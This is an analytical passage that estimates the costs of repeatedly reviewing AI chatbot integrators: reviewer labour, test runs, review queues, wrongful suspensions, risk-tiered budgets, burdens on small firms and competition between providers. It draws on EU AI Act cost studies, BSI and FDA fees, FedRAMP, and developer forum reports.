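The provider would easily notice if schools came to make up a fifth of the traffic, even though it couldn't be sure about any one user. A few younger siblings with borrowed passwords would raise the flagged share only from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the provider would need thousands of conversations to distinguish that increase from chance.

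The 60% figure may be optimistic for a study chatbot. A request to explain photosynthesis could come from a child, a biology student or a student teacher preparing a lesson. Blocking flagged users would also be unfair, since some of them would be adults. If the flagged share rose, the provider could ask the company for its customer list, which would show that it had started selling to schools.

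## What repeated checking costs providers and integrators

The $2,000 per review in the earlier examples covers little more than the reviewer's time. The integrator also has to prepare for each review, keep records, and wait for a decision before releasing some changes. If the provider suspends the integrator's product by mistake, the integrator loses income as well. A provider that looks only at its own budget will underestimate the total cost of its checks.

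| Cost | Who pays first | Who else may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labour | The provider | Integrators, through fees or higher prices |
| Evaluation runs | Whoever runs the tests | Integrators, through fees or higher prices |
| Record-keeping | Mostly the integrator | The integrator's customers, through higher prices |
| Delayed releases | The integrator | Users, who keep the old version |
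| Wrongful suspensions | The integrator | Users, who lose the product, and the provider, which loses sales |

### Reviewers' labour

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission what it would cost to assess a high-risk AI product under the EU's AI Act as first proposed. For a product that costs €170,000 to develop, an outside assessment would cost about €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of the development cost. The lower figure assumes that the company spends 75 hours preparing documents and pays the assessor €14,400 for 49 hours of work. It values the company's time at €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop considered too low for AI specialists.

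*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list from the standards and certification company BSI, lists €4,356 a day for assessing an AI system's documentation, data and models, with a minimum of three days. With the application fee of €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites, the minimum total is €19,603, which is within the range that Renda and colleagues estimated. BSI charges separately for assessing the company's quality management and for maintaining the certificate. BSI was still waiting to be designated as an assessor under the Act when it published the list.

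These totals are a poor guide to the cost of re-reviewing a chatbot, because an assessment under the Act also covers matters such as training data. The hourly rates are more useful. If one euro equals one dollar, $2,000 buys five hours at the €400 an hour that Renda and colleagues assumed for document review, but less than four at BSI's rate of €545. A small repeat check could cost less than $2,000. BSI charges €1,088, which covers two hours of work, to reissue a certificate after a change in its scope or the holder's name.

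The integrator's own staff may cost more than the reviewer. Renda and colleagues also priced an alternative in which the assessor audits a company's quality management system, the procedures it uses to control its work. Maintaining that system would cost €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 pays for a full-time employee and €9,000 for the outside audit. A company that already employs someone for this would pay little extra.

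### Fees for medical devices and cloud security

The FDA charges manufacturers less to review a change than to review a new high-risk device. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives these fees for the year from 1 October 2026:

| Submission | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| First application for a high-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Significant change to an approved device (180-day supplement) | $95,510 | $23,878 |
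| Minor change to an approved device (real-time supplement) | $44,571 | $11,143 |
| Change in how the manufacturer makes an approved device (30-day notice) | $10,188 | $5,094 |
| Clearance of a device equivalent to an existing one (510(k)) | $28,653 | $7,163 |

The fee for a 30-day notice is 1.6% of the fee for a first application. An AI provider could copy the ratios more easily than the amounts, since a prompt edit requires far less evidence than a heart valve. The fees also exclude the manufacturer's spending on testing and paperwork.

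Estimates of the cost of FedRAMP authorisation depend heavily on what a company counts. In *Cloud Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, eight cloud companies estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million pursuing an authorisation between 2020 and 2022. One reported about $367,000 but counted only its outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The federal agencies that sponsored these applications estimated costs of about $12,000 to $706,000 per service.

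These figures mostly cover first authorisations, and only one agency included the yearly assessments that follow. They also predate FedRAMP's newer, more automated rules. They don't show what re-checking a chatbot would cost, but they suggest that an assessor's fee may be a small part of the total cost.

### Test runs and records

The cost of running a set of test questions depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose a provider asks the study-help chatbot 20,000 risky questions, about enough to detect a doubling of the rare harms discussed earlier. If each question uses 1,000 tokens, including the system prompt and answer, the run uses 20 million tokens and costs $100 at an assumed average price of $5 per million. In 2021, the same run would have cost about $1,200 on OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, at the $60 per million tokens quoted on the company's review form.

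A second model can grade the answers, which might double the cost to $200. If a person also reads 1% of the answers, at one minute each, that takes 200 minutes and costs about $1,330 at $400 an hour. A provider that wants cheaper tests should therefore start by reducing the number of answers people read.

Testing is also the hardest cost to estimate from other industries. Renda and colleagues found costs ranging from €100 to €1 million and assumed an average of €10,000, but workshop experts did not endorse that figure. The experts thought AI tests might cost more at first because they lacked common procedures.

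The same study estimates that documents and record-keeping cost €4,390 for each regulated AI product. An ordinary integrator needs much less documentation than a maker of high-risk systems, and a company that already uses version control has most of a prompt log. But if 10,000 integrators each spent even a tenth of the estimate, the total would be €4.4 million, none of it in the provider's budget.

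Preparing for a review also takes time. For plugins that connect to a developer's server, OpenAI asks for the test cases, a video walkthrough, release notes and, if users must sign in, a test account with sample data. The account has to keep working for later reviews. OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection includes expired passwords and logins that require a text-message code. An integrator can therefore fail a review and have to rejoin the queue because of a login problem that doesn't affect its users' safety.

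### How long integrators wait

In its 2021 form, OpenAI promised a reply "typically within 2 business-days". The reply could be an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. Five years later, developers of ChatGPT apps wrote on OpenAI's forum about much longer waits. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer said that approval of an update had taken about two weeks. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, another said they had been waiting almost two months for approval of a small bug fix.

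In another thread, *App Review process timelines for ChatGPT App Store* (2026), developers mentioned waits of 14, 30 and 90 days, and one was used to waiting a day or two for mobile apps. In a third, *ChatGPT App Review Pending for 6+ Weeks, Is This Normal?*, one company submitted its app on 11 June and was still waiting more than six weeks later, and another said its previously approved plugin was also stuck.

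These reports come from forum posts, and a developer whose update went through in three days has little reason to post about it, so the typical wait may be much shorter. OpenAI doesn't publish figures that would show the typical wait. In its instructions, it tells developers that it can't estimate how long reviews of updates will take and doesn't accept requests to speed them up.

Some comparable checks have official figures for how long they take. Renda and colleagues report that a simplified French security certification takes around three months and a Dutch one up to two months. The FDA's 180-day supplement and 30-day notice are named for the time allowed for review.

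OpenAI staff blamed the delays mainly on a rise in submissions. In the thread about faster reviews, an employee added that OpenAI had deliberately slowed publication while rebuilding its systems to handle the volume, and that waits of more than a week should now be unusual. A developer in that thread believed, based on activity on their server, that reviewers had finished weeks before the decision arrived, in which case hiring more reviewers would not have shortened that part of the wait.

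When a shortage of reviewers is the cause, waits can grow quickly. If reviewers can handle 100 submissions a day and 120 arrive, 1,200 will be waiting after 60 working days, and a new submission will join a queue 12 working days long. Waits can be long even when there are enough reviewers on average, because submissions arrive unevenly. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer, the average time from submission to decision is:

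*h* / (1 − *u*)

Here *h* is the time a review takes and *u* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. With five-hour reviews, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time takes 25 working hours on average to return a decision, or about three days. At 95%, the average is 100 hours, or more than 12 days. The provider spends about 16% less on labour per review because it pays for less idle time, but integrators wait four times as long. A large team sharing one queue would have shorter waits, though they would still rise steeply as the team approached full capacity.

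Renda and colleagues call delayed market entry a major opportunity cost but do not estimate it. Suppose 10,000 integrators each submit one change a year, and each change is worth $100 a day to its integrator. Every day of waiting would then cost them $1 million in total, so a typical two-week wait would cost $14 million.

### Wrongful suspensions

A provider that checks thousands of deployments will sometimes act against a compliant product. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time without notice, for example over legal or security concerns, and lets the developer appeal. In the thread about faster reviews, a developer said that OpenAI had wrongly rejected an app after about two and a half months, then approved it on appeal. Another said that rejections had deleted everything entered in the submission form five times. A suspension takes up the developer's time, as these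 rejected submissions did, and also cuts off people who already depend on the product.

If a developer appeals an automated finding about a changed tool, OpenAI pauses automatic updates from the developer's server until it decides the appeal or the developer withdraws it. OpenAI says that fixing a valid problem and requesting a new scan is usually faster than appealing. Even a developer with a good case might change a harmless tool description just to resume its other updates.

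Losses from wrongful suspensions fall on a few integrators, even if the total may look small across all of them. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends 50 of its 10,000 integrators each year, and each loses $1,000 a day for five days. Those 50 companies would bear the entire $250,000 loss. If the study-help chatbot went offline during exam week, students would lose it when they needed it most, and some might not come back. A provider can reduce this harm by asking for an explanation before it suspends a product, unless the apparent danger is too serious to wait.

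### A budget for 10,000 integrators

At $2,000 a review, reviewing all 10,000 integrators every quarter would cost the provider $80 million a year. It could instead divide them by risk. The prices and group sizes in this example are invented:

| Group | Integrators | Checks per year | Price per check | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 12 full reviews | $2,000 | $4.8 million |
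| Medium risk | 1,800 | 4 short reviews | $500 | $3.6 million |
| Low risk | 8,000 | 1 automated check | $50 | $0.4 million |
| Total | 10,000 | | | $8.8 million |

The tiered scheme saves $71.2 million, even though the provider triples its spending on the high-risk group. Most of the saving comes from the low-risk group, whose quarterly reviews would have cost $64 million.

At the €400 an hour that Renda and colleagues assume, a $2,000 review takes five hours and a $500 review takes 1.25 hours. We can price those hours at BSI's rate. The table below changes one or two inputs at a time, again treating euros and dollars as equal.

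| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Original tiered scheme | $8.8 million |
| Automated checks cost twice as much | $9.2 million |
| Human reviews cost BSI's €545 an hour | $11.8 million |
| The low-risk group has monthly automated checks | $13.2 million |
| 400 integrators are high-risk instead of 200 | $13.6 million |
| BSI's hourly rate applies and each high-risk review takes its three-day minimum | $36.7 million |

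The total cost depends most on how many hours people spend on reviews. Using BSI's rate alone raises the total by about a third, but lengthening each high-risk review from five hours to three days then roughly triples it. The price of an automated check hardly affects the total in this scheme because each low-risk product has only one a year.

Automated checks can still create a lot of human work through false alarms. If the provider checked the 8,000 low-risk products every day and 1% of checks raised a false alarm, reviewers would have to investigate 29,200 false alarms a year. At $500 each, that would cost $14.6 million, more than the whole tiered scheme, even if the checks themselves were free.

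A provider may pay less by employing its own reviewers. The tiered scheme needs about 21,000 hours of human review a year, or 12 people working 1,750 hours each. At an assumed $150,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $1.8 million instead of the $8.4 million in the table. Quarterly reviews of everyone would take about 114 people. These figures assume that reviewers are never idle, so a provider that wanted short waits would need to hire more.

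The scheme also relies on putting each integrator in the right group. The study-help chatbot might well have started in the low-risk group because it had adult users and a working filter. An automated check of its prompt would not have found the missing filter in month 2, and nobody would have moved the company to the high-risk group when it became high-risk in month 5. The provider could reduce this problem by spending some of the savings on random tests of low-risk products through ordinary user accounts.

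### The burden on small integrators

A review takes a certain amount of work however small the company is. If the provider charged $2,000 for each quarterly review, an integrator with $40,000 in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on reviews, while one with $4 million would spend 0.2%. The smaller company might also have nobody whose job includes preparing for reviews.

Renda and colleagues modelled this by treating about half of the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system as fixed and the other half as proportional to the number of staff. A company of 50 people with no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, including certification of one product. A company of 100 would pay €264,400 to €401,450, so the smaller company would pay about 60% more per employee.

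Critics of the AI Act used the highest of these figures in the debate over its effect on small companies. An EU official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 would be a "truly exceptional case", since it was the maximum for a 100-person company building a quality system from scratch. The official said most of the companies concerned already had such systems under product-safety law. Mueller, one of the critics, stood by his calculations. In a related dispute, CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the EU study, objected to another organisation's claim that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending, saying the main costs applied only to high-risk systems.

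The UK government noted in its work on AI regulation that the EU study had calculated only the overall cost of compliance. Even if correct, that total doesn't show whether small firms are disproportionately affected or what costs companies pass on to consumers.

Companies that build large models are in a very different position. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the heaviest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in such a model. The Future Society used this estimate to argue for stricter rules. It is a poor guide to integrators' costs, because their products may cost thousands of times less to build.

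Lower fees for smaller companies can ease their burden. The FDA charges small businesses a quarter of the standard fee for most applications, but half for a 30-day notice. BSI gives the smallest companies a discount of only 20%, so they still pay €10,454 for the three-day minimum. Participants in the workshop held by Renda and colleagues also suggested that small companies could share the cost of quality systems, and some cited Singapore, which subsidises testing.

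Fees that vary with risk don't always help small companies, because a two-person company can make a high-risk product such as a chatbot for children. If it has to pay the full fee, the company may feel pressure to describe its users as adults. A provider could discount the fee for that company without reducing the number of reviews, and recover the difference from larger customers.

### Postponed safety fixes

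Slow reviews can discourage integrators from improving their products. In the thread about faster reviews, a developer with a list of small changes hesitated to work on them if approval might take another 90 days. Another held back an approved app to fix a bug, and expected to wait three more months for approval of the fix. Neither mentioned a safety problem, but an integrator that finds a minor one faces the same choice and may save the fix for its next big release.

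The provider can avoid much of this repeated checking by approving a range of changes in advance, so that a fix within the range needs no review. Automation also helps if one disputed change doesn't hold up the others. OpenAI's daily scan, for example, evaluates each changed tool in a plugin separately.

Some fixes will still need a person to review them. BSI charges €10,925 a day, two and a half times its standard rate, for "dedicated" reviews, which make the timing more predictable. If an AI provider sold faster reviews in this way, a rich company's new feature could be reviewed before a small company's safety fix. Giving urgent safety fixes priority at no extra charge would be safer. In the budget above, 500 additional five-hour reviews of these fixes a year would cost $1 million.

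### Losing integrators to providers with fewer checks

A provider that checks its integrators strictly may lose some of them to a less strict one. When PIRG's testers signed up with five providers in 2026, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, so an integrator that wants to avoid the question can choose one of the other four. It can also download a published model and run it on its own machines, where no provider sees its prompts.

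The integrators that leave may be riskier than those that stay. A company that has something to hide, or that changes its product every day, has more reason to leave than one with a harmless product and good records. The strict provider's remaining customers would then look safer on average even if the total harm to users had not fallen. Harm could rise if the departing companies lost the safeguards that the provider ran for them. A provider deciding how strict to be therefore has to consider where its riskiest customers would go.

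Some integrators stay with their provider because switching would mean testing a new model and adapting their prompts to it, and running a model themselves requires computers and skilled staff. A $50 check once a year gives a company in the low-risk group little reason to switch. A two-month wait for every update is a stronger reason, so a provider worried about competition might do better to shorten its queue than to cut its fees.

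An approval can also attract customers. A school choosing between two study chatbots might prefer the one that somebody checks regularly, if the school can tell which one that is. But even a formal requirement doesn't always create this demand. US policy required federal agencies to use cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, but GAO found that nine agencies reported using unauthorised ones in early fiscal year 2023. Officials at two agencies said some of these services met specific needs or were in use before the programme began. GAO also blamed weak monitoring of compliance.

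If the law required all providers to make similar checks, integrators could no longer avoid them by changing provider. They could still avoid them by running a model themselves, so the law would also have to apply to integrators. Regulators would then need to find and inspect thousands of small integrators, and they would have no provider's records of those integrators' prompts and traffic.
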